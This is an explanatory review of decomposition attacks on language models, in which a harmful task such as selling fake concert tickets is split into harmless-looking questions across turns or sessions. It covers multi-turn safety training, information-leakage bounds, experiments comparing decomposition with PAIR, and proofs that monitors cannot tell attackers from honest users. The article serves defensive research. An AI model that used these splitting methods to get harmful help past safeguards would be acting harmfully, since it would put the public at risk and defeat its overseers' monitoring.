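# Harmful requests split into harmless-looking questions, and what safety training on conversations can do about them

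## What a split request is, and what a model learns from conversation data

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. In a *decomposition attack*, an attacker gets around this training by splitting a harmful task into questions that the model would answer individually, then combining the answers into the result that the model would have refused to produce. Each question is a *fragment* of the task, and combining the answers is called *assembly*.

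Researchers have tried to counter such attacks by training models on whole conversations, so that they learn to refuse once the questions add up to something harmful. Whether this teaches a model to combine intent across turns is an empirical question. The approach is also limited by design, because an attacker can ask the questions in separate conversations or combine the answers somewhere the model has no access to. Judging either point requires knowing what information the model has when it answers and what training on a conversation does.

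### One task, four questions

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. Someone wants to sell fake concert tickets. An assistant would probably refuse to help with that, so the person asks four other questions instead: what security features tickets carry, how to print images at home, how to take photos for an online listing, and which marketplaces handle resale. The questions share almost no vocabulary, and only the person's plan connects them.

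Many people ask each of these questions for honest reasons. A fan who has bought a ticket from a stranger wants to know whether it is real, a photographer wants to print at home, someone selling a used bicycle needs decent photos, and someone who falls ill before a concert wants to resell their seat. A *matched benign request* asks for the same information as a fragment, but comes from someone who will not combine the answer into anything harmful. The two can be worded identically. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the attacker's version is harmful because its answer is combined with the others. Even all four questions together are weak evidence of harmful intent. A volunteer at a small theatre's box office might ask them all in an afternoon, because the volunteer prints the tickets, wants them to be hard to copy, and lists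 returned seats online.

Refusing every fragment would therefore withhold useful information from people with legitimate reasons to ask. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to. One of its examples is a person who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer could help someone make a dangerous compound, but it also keeps people safe. Anthropic does not want the model to assume that an unhelpful answer is the safe choice.

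Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the definition in symbols. A user with a harmful aim writes requests q₁, …, qₖ that together accomplish the aim, though no single qᵢ does. Sun and colleagues add two practical conditions for a task to count as a test case. The service must refuse the task when asked for it outright, and the attacker's own model must be unable to do it unaided, since otherwise the attacker gains nothing by splitting it. The ticket scheme would fail the second condition because a search engine would answer all four questions, so it illustrates the attack's structure but not its danger.

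Researchers split tasks into different numbers of questions. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Speak Out of Turn*, averaged 2.43 questions per task when splitting by hand. Liao and colleagues fixed the number at five for their main experiment, and the split tasks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark have between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that when they split a task into more questions, a small open model's internal representations of those questions were more like its representations of benign ones.

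### Where the questions go and where the answers meet

A *session* is one conversation in which the model can see the earlier turns; a new session starts without them. The information the model has depends on whether the attacker stays in one session and on who assembles the pieces. The possible cases fall into three settings.

In setting A, the attacker asks all the fragments in one session. By the time the ticket seller asks about resale sites, the model's input contains the earlier questions about security features, printing and photos, along with the model's answers, so it includes whatever evidence of the plan exists. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's state at a given turn as every earlier question and reply, plus the current question.

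The *closing turn* of such a session is the first turn whose answer, combined with the earlier answers, would be sufficient for the harmful task. Among the seller's four questions, it is whichever one the seller asks last, whether that is the question about resale sites or the one about home printing. The wording of a fragment doesn't show whether it is the closing turn, so a model can recognise it only by keeping track of what it has already answered.

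Setting B puts the fragments in separate sessions. Liao and colleagues note that this takes no skill, since the user only has to start a fresh chat, switch threads or move to another interface. When the printing question arrives, the model's input contains that question and nothing about tickets. The provider may keep records of all four sessions, but the model does not ordinarily read them before answering. Memory features are a partial exception. Some providers now let an assistant draw on saved notes or past chats, so a remark about tickets might turn up in the session about printing. But the memory feature has to retrieve the right remark, and it does not help when the attacker spreads the fragments over several accounts or providers.

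In setting C, which can be combined with either of the others, the attacker puts the answers together outside the service. The ticket seller can do this without help. For harder tasks, Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker runs a second model locally and uses it to write the final answer. This model is weaker than the guarded one but answers any request. *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) divides the work into three roles: splitting the question, answering the pieces and combining the answers. The guarded model is only needed to answer the pieces.

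| Setting | What the model's input holds when it answers a fragment | Does anyone ask the model to combine the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| A, with assembly by the model | All earlier questions and answers | Yes, in a later turn |
| A with C | All earlier questions and answers | No |
| B, with the answers pasted into a last session | That fragment alone | Yes, in the last session |
| B with C | That fragment alone | No |

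An attacker who uses separate sessions loses much of the advantage by pasting the answers into a final one, because that session shows the model the whole task. In the attacks that Liao and colleagues and Brown and colleagues study, the attacker both asks the questions separately and combines the answers outside the model.

### Escalation and scrambled prompts

Papers on attacks over several turns often treat decomposition together with gradual escalation. In an escalating conversation, the attacker starts with something innocent and moves step by step towards the forbidden request, so that a late turn is itself harmful. The ticket seller would be escalating if, after some small talk about concerts, the last message asked for a design that buyers would take for a real ticket. A model could refuse that message based on its content alone, if the earlier turns had not made it more likely to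 comply. In a decomposition attack, there may be no such message, and none of the model's answers has to break its rules. Brown and colleagues test decomposition and an escalation attack, Crescendo, as separate methods.

Zhou and colleagues' early study falls in between. They split each question over several turns of one dialogue, then had the model combine or invert its earlier answers in a final turn. They report that the models' safety training failed only in that last turn. For comparison, they also put all the sub-questions into a single message. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated about 18% of GPT-3.5's outputs harmful then, against 48% to 56% when the questions came over several turns. The models are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that spreading the questions over turns had an effect beyond that of the milder wording.

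The distinction affects how to interpret training results. Guo and colleagues, for instance, sort the attacks they train against into four kinds: inverting the purpose of a question, decomposition, role play, and mixtures of these. A model whose overall score improves on these attacks may have become better at refusing openly harmful late turns without learning much about fragments.

Scrambled prompts also involve pieces, but they differ from split requests. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes "reconstruction attacks", in which an attacker hides the parts of a harmful question in a longer text and instructs the model to put them together and respond. The whole harmful question is in the input, so a filter that undid the scrambling would find something to block, while a question about home printing contains nothing to unscramble.

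### Training on conversations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, and then *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples showing the behaviour they want. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter, explains that software writes a whole dialogue as one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model processes the earlier turns as the text that comes before the reply.

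A training example therefore has two parts, a dialogue history h and a desired reply y. For the third turn of the ticket conversation, h consists of the questions about security features and printing, the answers to both, and the new question about photos. The training software computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing the desired reply:

loss = −log p(y | h)

p(y | h) is the probability that the model gives to the reply y, given the input h. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7; as the probability approaches 1, the loss approaches zero. A real reply has many tokens, so the software calculates a loss for each token, given h and the tokens before it, and adds up the losses. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole set of examples.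 The user's words usually count only as context, so the model "learns how to respond, not how to ask" (Lambert, *Lecture 2*).

Safety comes from the choice of y, not from the formula itself. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, adds a separate term for benign data to keep the model useful, and uses a coefficient to balance the two. Zhou and colleagues observed in 2024 that each example in the safety data for this kind of fine-tuning typically consisted of one request and one reply. With such data, h never holds more than one question, so the model has no examples from which to learn what several questions add up to when taken together.

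Multi-turn safety data fill that gap, and the developer must decide where in the dialogue the refusal belongs. Suppose the assistant in a training dialogue answers the ticket seller's first three questions and refuses at the last turn. The RLHF Book chapter gives two common ways of computing the loss on such a dialogue. If the developer counts only the final reply, the model learns just the refusal, with the three earlier answers as context. If the developer counts every assistant reply, the model also learns to keep answering the earlier questions, which is what honest askers need. Developers can also split a long dialogue into several examples, one for each reply. Each example leaves out all later turns, so the one for the photo question does not contain the question about resale sites.

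The benign data need the same care. If every training dialogue that mentions ticket security and home printing ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever the two subjects appear together, even when the theatre volunteer asks for help. Developers can guard against this with *hard negatives*, which are harmless dialogues built to closely resemble the harmful ones.

In *preference training*, by contrast, each example holds two replies to the same history, and the training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. *MUSE* (2025) applies this turn by turn, with pairs of safe and unsafe replies taken from risky middle turns as well as from the turn at which an attack succeeds. Guo and colleagues simulate the rest of the dialogue from each of two candidate replies, score the two endings, and train the model towards the reply that led to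 the better one. Later turns of the same session therefore shape the training signal, but the trained model still has only the history available when it replies.

A *monitor* is a separate system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful, leaving the model that answers the user unchanged. Its training can use the same loss with a different target. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), for example, h is a dialogue between a user and a model, and y is a piece of safety reasoning with a warning, which the system adds to the user's prompt when it detects a risk. A *stateless* monitor judges only the current request, while a *stateful* one also uses earlier requests. Pramod and colleagues include this choice in their definition of a monitor and call it the monitor's "view". Whoever runs the service sets the view and could in principle include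 text from other sessions.

For the model, h is whatever the session contains. The loss is conditional only on h, so the asker's identity, the questions in other sessions and the later use of the answer enter the formula only if some trace of them is in the text. When the ticket seller opens a new session and asks how to print images at home, h is that one question. A photographer who types the same words produces the same h, so the model has the same distribution over replies, p(y | h), for both.

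## What theory says about harm built from harmless answers

Even if a model cannot tell the ticket seller from the photographer, its provider might hope to guarantee that no combination of its replies adds up to anything seriously harmful. Two theoretical accounts address whether this is possible. One measures how much an attacker can learn from a set of permitted answers, and works out what would be lost by limiting it. The other relates the risk from combined answers to how closely the model imitates its training data.

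### How much a permitted answer gives away

Most safety tests check whether a model produced a forbidden output. Every answer in a decomposition attack can pass that check, so *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) measures how much the answers change the attacker's beliefs. The paper calls this attacker an *inferential adversary*, someone who infers a forbidden answer from permitted ones.

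Take a harmful question with one correct answer. Let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to that answer before asking the model anything, and p_after the probability after reading the model's replies. The *impermissible information leakage* is

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures the proportional rise in belief. Alone, it would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold, although only the first leaves the attacker nearly sure. Multiplying by p_after makes the leakage 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, using natural logarithms. If the harmful question has several correct answers, the definition adds up the terms for all of them, and if the replies are random, it averages over them. Belief in wrong answers doesn't count, because an attacker convinced of something false is no threat.

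The definition needs p_before because a measure that ignored prior knowledge would have to count even single letters as dangerous. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, points out that any harmful text can be broken into permitted parts, down to single letters, and that a useful model has to be able to print letters. But someone who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text, so for that person p_before is 1 and the leakage is zero.

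### A limit on every answer

Suppose the provider puts a filter between the model and its users, and the filter caps the expected leakage of each answer at some small number ε. If the attacker asks each question in a new session, the filter cannot take the earlier answers into account. Glukhov and colleagues ask how much k such answers can leak together, and state this bound:

total leakage ≤ kε + a term for dependence between the answers

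The second term measures how much the replies still vary together once the forbidden answer is fixed. According to the paper, this term is zero if fixing the answer leaves the replies independent of each other or fully determined. The total leakage is then the sum of the leakage from each reply, so five replies capped at 0.02 each would leak at most 0.1.

The bound fails for leakage as the paper defines it. For example, suppose a forger knows that a venue's staff check one of three features on a ticket (a watermark, a foil strip or a hologram) and considers each equally likely. The hologram is the forbidden answer. One harmless question reveals whether staff check the watermark, and another reveals whether they check the foil strip. To the forger, the first reply has a two-thirds chance of being "no", which would raise belief in the hologram from 1/3 to 1/2. The expected leakage is therefore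 2/3 × 1/2 × log 1.5, or 0.135, and the same is true of the second question. With both replies, the forger has a one-third chance of becoming certain that it is the hologram, so the expected leakage is 1/3 × log 3, or 0.366. This exceeds 0.270, the sum of the two separate leakages, even though the feature fully determines both replies and the dependence term is zero.

The proof wrongly drops a leftover term as non-negative. A sum over every possible answer would be non-negative, but leakage counts only the forbidden ones. The bound does hold for ordinary mutual information, which would count everything the forger learns about all three features. A provider could cap that instead, but this would also limit what people learn about permitted answers. If anything, correcting the mistake strengthens the paper's broader argument, because two replies that each give away little can together give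 away more than the sum of what each gives away alone.

Privacy researchers have run into a similar problem. Glukhov and colleagues adapted their bound from *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), which studies a family of privacy definitions in which the data holder specifies what is secret and what is already known about the data. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) constructs a procedure that satisfies such a definition when run once but reveals the secret after three runs on average. Requiring the guarantee to hold for every possible state of prior knowledge makes the privacy losses add up properly again, but it ruins the usefulness of the data.

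### What the limit costs honest users

The defence that Glukhov and colleagues analyse borrows from a survey technique called *randomised response*. For each question, the service returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise sends an empty reply. An empty reply leaks nothing, so the expected leakage falls in proportion to t. The provider sets

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage that any single answer could cause)

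or t = 1 if the ratio is larger than that. If the worst answer would leak 0.5 and the cap is 0.1, the service answers one question in five. The random draw takes no account of who is asking, so the photographer also gets one answer in five, and the service keeps a fifth of its usefulness wherever it applies the defence. To keep five answers to a total of 0.1, even on the assumption that leakage adds up, the cap per answer would have to be 0.02 and the service would answer one question in 25.

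An attacker can also keep asking the same question until they get an answer. Every attempt counts towards k in the theory, but a provider can only limit someone to k attempts if it can tell that the attempts come from the same person. The defence seems more useful for making the trade-off precise than for deployment, and Glukhov and colleagues report no experiment with it.

They also derive a limit that applies to any filter with such a cap. It concerns an honest user who wants to learn the answer to some question of their own. What this user can learn from one reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

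- the cap ε
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the harmful answer
- whatever the reply teaches an attacker about permitted answers

The harmful question and attacker that make this sum smallest set the limit. For the theatre volunteer who wants tickets that are hard to copy, the second quantity may be close to zero, because the forger needs to know nearly the same things. The volunteer can then learn little more than ε, unless the reply also contains a good deal of information about permitted matters. Knowing about ticket security doesn't help answer a question about how to make soup, so there the second quantity is as large as everything there is to learn, and the theorem imposes no real limit.

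Glukhov and colleagues write that proper defences will "inevitably" sacrifice usefulness. The theorem supports this where honest and harmful uses require the same knowledge, which is also where decomposition attacks operate. It doesn't show that a provider has to make its whole service worse.

### Whose prior knowledge?

The cap on leakage has to hold for actual attackers, but the provider doesn't know what they already know. An answer that raises a novice's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks 1.98, while one that raises an expert's from 0.95 to 0.99 leaks 0.04. Glukhov and colleagues therefore have the provider choose a set of possible prior beliefs and apply the cap to whichever gives the largest leak.

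Much of what the theory concludes depends on this choice. Suppose the set includes a forger who has gathered everything except how to print the tickets, perhaps from another company's model. The printing question then completes the task, even if it is the first question in the session, and its answer may leak nearly all there is to leak. The same is true of any other fragment if the set includes a forger who lacks only that one. A provider that guards against all these forgers has to treat each fragment as if it completed the task, which lowers t. If the provider leaves them out, its guarantee doesn't cover people who split their questions between services.

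This problem is older than language models. A lecture from Duke University (2012) presents the "no free lunch" theorem for data privacy, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in 2011. It shows that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what an adversary already knows. Leakage is therefore well defined only relative to an assumed attacker. Researchers can specify an attacker in an experiment, but a deployed service cannot directly measure what a user believes.

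### What the experiments add

Glukhov and colleagues used a second language model as the attacker in their experiments, which let them measure p_before and p_after. They took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a question set meant as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and kept 744 that safety filters would have flagged if asked directly. The attackers were small open models, such as Mistral-7B. They could ask a much larger model behind several filters up to six subquestions, in two rounds of three, and then had to choose an answer.

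On one biology question, the attacker initially gave the correct option a probability of 10% and a wrong one 84%. After receiving answers to three subquestions about background facts, it gave the correct option 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25.

The researchers compared decomposition with PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model complies. Decomposition extracted more information on average and set off the filters less often. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives figures from a smaller experiment. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, mean leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. The filters flagged 0.34 interactions per attack for decomposition and 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry, the difference in leakage was smaller (0.48 against 0.32)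 and could easily have been chance.

In the 2025 version, Glukhov and colleagues also tested a model after *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The model's accuracy on WMDP dropped from 66% to 37.5%, but they report that decomposition still worked about as well against it. This may be because the unlearning removed answers to questions like those in the test but left much of the background knowledge needed to answer the fragments.

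These results show that replies which pass the filters can greatly change an attacker's beliefs. They are weaker evidence of real harm, because choosing one of four options is much easier than carrying out a task, and the experts behind WMDP did not regard its questions as explicitly dangerous in themselves. Decomposition also failed in many cases. Some subquestions left out context that the larger model needed, especially when the original question was about a given piece of code. Some facts can't be split into useful parts, and in one such case the attacker's "subquestion" repeated the original question.

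### How better answers become better fragments

Leakage depends on the attacker's knowledge. Liao and colleagues look instead at the model, and ask what happens to the risk from combined answers as models get better at predicting text. Their theorem compares two sources of answers:

- P_n(x | q) is the probability that the deployed model, of size n, gives answer x to a permitted question q.
- P*(x | q) is the corresponding probability under the *reference distribution*, the pattern of answers implicit in the training data. A model with unlimited data and capacity would learn exactly this distribution.

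The *excess loss*, Δ_n, is how much worse the deployed model predicts reference answers than the reference distribution does, averaged over permitted questions. It uses the same kind of loss as training, −log P_n(x | q), and is zero when the model matches the reference distribution exactly.

The attacker draws up k permitted questions, gets an independent answer to each, and passes the answers to a composer C, which may be a person or another model. F is the set of combined results that count as forbidden. R(n) is the probability that the combined result falls in F when the answers come from the deployed model, and R* is the probability when they come from the reference distribution. If each question, taken by itself, follows the same distribution that defines Δ_n, then

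|R(n) − R*| ≤ √(kΔ_n / 2)

The proof starts from the fact that excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one is from the other. The answers are independent, so the divergences for k questions add up to kΔ_n. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, because the composer works only with what they contain. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with divergence D differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability of any event, including the event that the result is forbidden.

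With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the gap is at most √0.025, or about 0.158. With an excess loss of 0.001, it is at most 0.05. If answers from the reference distribution would produce the forbidden result 30% of the time, the deployed model's risk is between about 14% and 46% at the larger loss and between 25% and 35% at the smaller one.

If the training data contain the ingredients of a harmful result, a model that imitates the data closely will supply them to anyone who asks the right harmless questions. This can happen even when the data contain no harmful instructions and none of the model's answers breaks a rule. Better knowledge of printing and photography makes the model more useful to the photographer, but the ticket seller's fragments come from the same knowledge.

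### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how far a model's risk can be from the reference risk, R*, in either direction. If a weak model had a risk of 40% and R* were 30%, closer imitation would eventually make the model safer. If R* is close to zero, closer imitation pushes the model's risk towards zero as well. Liao and colleagues say that the result is conditional and that larger models do not have to be riskier. They separately assume that excess loss does not rise as models grow.

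The example also requires a smaller excess loss per token than it may appear to, because Δ_n is the excess loss for a whole answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and an excess loss of 0.01 per token, Δ_n is 1, and the limit for five questions is √2.5, or about 1.58. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit in this case. To get the limit of 0.158, the excess loss would have to be about 0.0001 per token. Liao and colleagues do not report an excess loss for any real model, and measuring one would be hard because nobody has direct access to P*.

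When safety training teaches a model to refuse some permitted questions, it deliberately moves the model away from the reference distribution, which raises the model's excess loss and loosens the limit. This is a reason to expect less from the theorem for commercial assistants than for models trained only to imitate text. The theorem also assumes the list of questions is fixed in advance, but the attacker in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments used the first round of answers to write the second round of questions.

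R(n) also has no baseline for what the composer could do without the model's answers. If the composer could produce the forbidden result unaided, R(n) and R* would both equal 1, and the theorem would hold with a gap of zero even though the model had contributed nothing. Glukhov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing beliefs before and after the attack, but their approach requires specifying the attacker.

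### Withholding the instructions and keeping the facts

Liao and colleagues tested the underlying idea on small models trained from scratch. They took 100 sets of instructions from WikiHow, a site of everyday how-to articles, and used a language model to break each set into separate facts. They added the facts to ordinary web text but left out the instructions themselves. They then trained three-layer models of five widths, from 32 to 512, and measured how much probability each model assigned to the withheld instructions.

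The wider models predicted the withheld text better. They could not have memorised the full instructions, which never appeared in training. But wider models tend to predict all text better, so the result has to be judged against the control, which the paper describes in two different ways. According to the main text, the control is a different set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the training data. A growing advantage for the first set would then be hard to interpret, because the models had seen the facts for both sets. According to the appendix, the researchers trained one group of models on facts from the first set and another on facts from the second, then tested both groups on instructions from the first. That would be a good control, because only one group had seen the relevant facts. The advantage grew with width, and if the appendix is right, this is evidence that wider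 models make more use of scattered facts.

Even then, the experiment tests something different from the theorem. The model is trained on the facts and then scores the complete instructions, so the combining happens inside the model, and nobody asks it separate questions or combines its answers. The facts also keep the names, quantities and technical terms of the original articles, so a model could predict the withheld text better by picking up those details without learning how the steps fit together. Liao and colleagues' comparison of existing models on 600 harmful tasks comes closer to a real attack because a separate program combines the answers.

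## Why nothing inside one session shows where an answer will go

The leakage bounds assume that one attacker receives all the answers. But a question about home printing may come from a photographer or from someone who has already asked about ticket security through another account, and the service can't tell which. Sun and colleagues prove that if an attacker uses identities the service cannot connect, the service's records are consistent with both cases. Their proof concerns monitors that allow or block requests, but the argument also limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

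### Two worlds with the same record

*Linkage* is a service's ability to tell that requests from different sessions or accounts come from the same person. Suppose four accounts that the service cannot link each ask one of the ticket seller's questions on the same afternoon. One person might control all four accounts and copy the answers into one file. Or the accounts might belong to four strangers (the fan, the photographer, the bicycle seller and the person who fell ill), each of whom keeps only their own answer. The questions, accounts, times and order are the same in both cases.

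Any policy for answering or refusing must then act the same way in both worlds. Its input at the first question is the same in each, so its decision is too. If the policy involves chance, we can suppose that the random draws also match. At the second question, the record also contains the first question and the decision on it, which are identical in both worlds, so the second decision is the same, and so on for the third and fourth. A policy that answers all four questions does no harm in the second world but gives the forger a complete set of answers in the first. Refusing the printing question stops the forger, but the same policy then turns away a photographer in the second world.

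The proposition applies only when no group of requests that the service can link completes the task by itself, and when the policy at least sometimes answers the full set. The second condition is needed because a policy that refuses everything is safe in both worlds, even though it cannot distinguish between them.

The result also holds for more capable monitors. Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender with unlimited computing power, the full history of every user's requests and correct labels for all the links that the service can make. This defender also knows which piece of which harmful task each request would supply, but not who will hold the answers afterwards. A real monitor restricted to the same record can do no better, because the ideal defender could always ignore its extra information and copy the real monitor's decisions.

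A provider can still guess that four ticket questions in one afternoon come from one person, and a monitor that groups requests by topic and timing might often be right. But the guess depends on an assumption about how attackers and honest users behave, which the provider cannot confirm from the record, and the attacker chooses when to ask and how to word the questions.

### What training can change

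Sun and colleagues do not fine-tune a model to refuse fragments, so the following is an inference from their argument. When the photographer and the ticket seller type the same printing question into new sessions, the model receives the same input from both. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but both users get the new weights. If training raises the chance of refusal from zero to 30% for the ticket seller, it does so for the photographer as well. Training can therefore make a model refuse a fragment, or answer it less fully, for everyone who asks in those words, but not just for those who will assemble the answers.

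Anthropic's constitution for Claude recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, and describes the model's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Others are fine to answer even if most senders intend harm, because the harm they could do is small. The document suggests that thinking in policies can also help when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking chunks. A model can learn such a policy from training, but the policy takes into account everyone who might send the message and does not identify which of them intend harm.

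*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer some questions less fully instead of refusing them. The method is aimed at *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In one example, a user asks for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. An older model, o3, fully answered one version of the question but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifics and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed fireworks technician who sent that message would get the same limited help.

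In the reinforcement learning stage of this training, the model tries out answers and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Two scores between 0 and 1 determine the reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer. Suppose a detailed answer to the printing question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a vague one 0.4. Neither breaks a rule, so both score 1 for safety, and training favours the detailed answer. To reverse this, OpenAI would have to treat details about home printing as unsafe. If the detailed answer then scored 0.3 for safety, its reward would drop to 0.27, below the vague answer's 0.4, and the model would learn to be vague with photographers too.

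Yuan and colleagues found in a controlled comparison that this method made answers to dual-use prompts safer than training on refusals did. This helps when a single answer could do harm if it were detailed enough. But the reward has no term for what an answer adds to other answers, so when a fragment is harmless by itself, the model gets the highest reward for answering it in full.

### Clues in the wording

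Training can teach a model to respond to signs of intent in the text. A question about how to print a ticket that will fool the door staff contains evidence of intent, unlike the photographer's question. But *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that this kind of context comes from the user, who can make it up. A forger can leave out the door staff and mention a photography hobby.

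Models do not respond to such clues very reliably in any case. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched prompts with the same task but different apparent intent, found that some models changed their behaviour after minor paraphrases. Better training could make a model treat different wordings of the printing question alike, whoever wrote them.

Training data can also make a model look better at spotting attackers than it is. In Sun and colleagues' collection of requests, all 11,393 matched benign requests began with the same 162-character passage, and none of the original attack requests did. A simple classifier based on words and character sequences scored 0.9999 at telling the two kinds apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After the researchers deleted the passage and some other template text, its score dropped to 0.49. A developer who fine-tuned a model on data with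 a similar quirk might see excellent results on a test set that shared the quirk, even though the model had learned nothing about who would combine the answers.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that a provider should not count on writing style to reveal requests written by an attacker's software. They compared requests written by the small model that their simulated attacker runs locally with requests for the same functions written by a commercial model. Three classifiers rated the attacker's versions as less suspicious on average. The researchers had no way to observe real traffic, so the result doesn't show that attackers and honest users are indistinguishable there.

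### Activations, filters and further training

Besides reading the text of a request, a provider could examine the model's *activations* (the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text), filter each answer before sending it, or keep updating the model's weights on incoming requests. Sun and colleagues prove that none of these methods reveals who will combine the answers, as long as the provider computes the results from the same record.

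The proof repeats the earlier argument with one more step. Before each decision, the service computes a signal from the record so far, possibly using randomness. The record is the same in both worlds, so the signal is too, given the same random draws. The policy therefore makes the same decision in each world, and that decision becomes part of the record for the next round. The underlying principle is the *data processing inequality* of information theory, which implies that if data contain no information about a fact, no computation on those data can produce any.

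The same weights process the same printing question and produce the same activations, whether or not the asker has three other answers in a file. An output filter also receives the same candidate answer in both cases. Updating the weights changes the model, but the updates come from the same requests by the same rule, so the new model is the same in both cases. Generating extra answers, summarising earlier requests or searching for similar ones does not distinguish the two cases either.

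These tools can still help work out what a request would supply. Brown and colleagues' finding that fragments come to resemble benign questions inside a small model is about how hard fragments are to recognise. A better classifier might solve that problem, and the ideal defender is assumed to have solved it already. An output filter can also remove a risky detail so the forger gets less, but the photographer then loses it too.

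### How many harmless requests a block costs

A provider that cannot single out the forger's request can still stop the attack by refusing some of the harmless requests along with it. Sun and colleagues work out how many it must refuse. In their theorem, the *attack success rate* is the probability that the attacker obtains every fragment of a task, taking the task that the defender protects least well. The lowest rate that any defender can achieve is

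attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched benign requests the defender blocks during one attack. D is the smallest number it would have to block to be sure of stopping every task. Each task adds to D the number of benign requests matched to one of its fragments, the one with the fewest matches.

If the ticket scheme is the only task and each of its four fragments has nine matched benign requests, then ten people ask about home printing, and one of them is the forger. Refusing all ten stops the attack, because the forger needs every fragment. The service has then refused nine harmless requests, and it can answer the other three questions for everyone. D is therefore 9, and full protection means B = 9.

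To get half protection, the service can toss a coin before the attack begins and refuse all ten printing questions on heads and none on tails. The attack then succeeds half the time. The service refuses an average of 4.5 harmless requests out of nine, and the formula gives 1 − 4.5/9 = 0.5.

No other way of choosing which requests to block does better under the theorem's assumptions. Since nothing distinguishes the forger's request from the nine others, each of the nine is as likely to be blocked as the forger's. Blocking the forger's request for any fragment with probability r therefore means blocking 9r harmless requests on average. Spreading the blocks over several fragments can stop fewer attacks, because the service will sometimes block two fragments when one was enough. If it blocked each of the four questions independently with probability 1/8, it would also refuse 4.5 harmless requests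 on average, but it would stop the attack only about 41% of the time.

The formula holds on these assumptions:

- The attacker asks for each fragment once and does not try again after a refusal.
- The known fragments are the only way to complete the task.
- Each request belongs to one fragment of one task, so a single block never disrupts two tasks.
- Among the requests for a fragment, nothing the service can observe makes one more likely than another to be the attacker's.
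- The defender knows which fragment of each task has the fewest matched benign requests, and makes one random draw for the whole attack.

The formula depends most on the fourth assumption, which Sun and colleagues call *role exchangeability*. It means that an attacker and an honest user could swap places without any visible change. If attackers write or behave differently from honest users, the defender can do better than the formula. Several of the other assumptions favour the defender. A real forger could retry, or split the task in a way the provider had not thought of.

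The more ordinary the fragments are, the more honest people the service has to refuse. If 999 honest people asked each question instead of nine, the service would have to refuse 999 of them to be sure of stopping the same forger. The share of matched benign requests refused would still be one in four, because the service refuses everyone who asks one particular question out of four equally common ones.

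### When the service can recognise honest users

Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 synthetic programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked outright. The tasks have 365 fragments, about four each. With one matched benign request per fragment, stopping every attack would mean refusing 91 of 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%, close to the one in four of the ticket example. The full collection has 11,393 matched benign requests, spread unevenly over the fragments. A defender can therefore refuse fewer of them by blocking the fragment in each task that has the fewest matches, which brings the total to 1,998 requests, or 17.54%.

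If a provider were willing to refuse only 1% of these requests, B would be about 114, and by the formula the attack would still succeed about 94% of the time. To stop a quarter of the tasks, the provider would have to refuse 2.23% of the requests, if it could choose the tasks that take the fewest refusals to stop.

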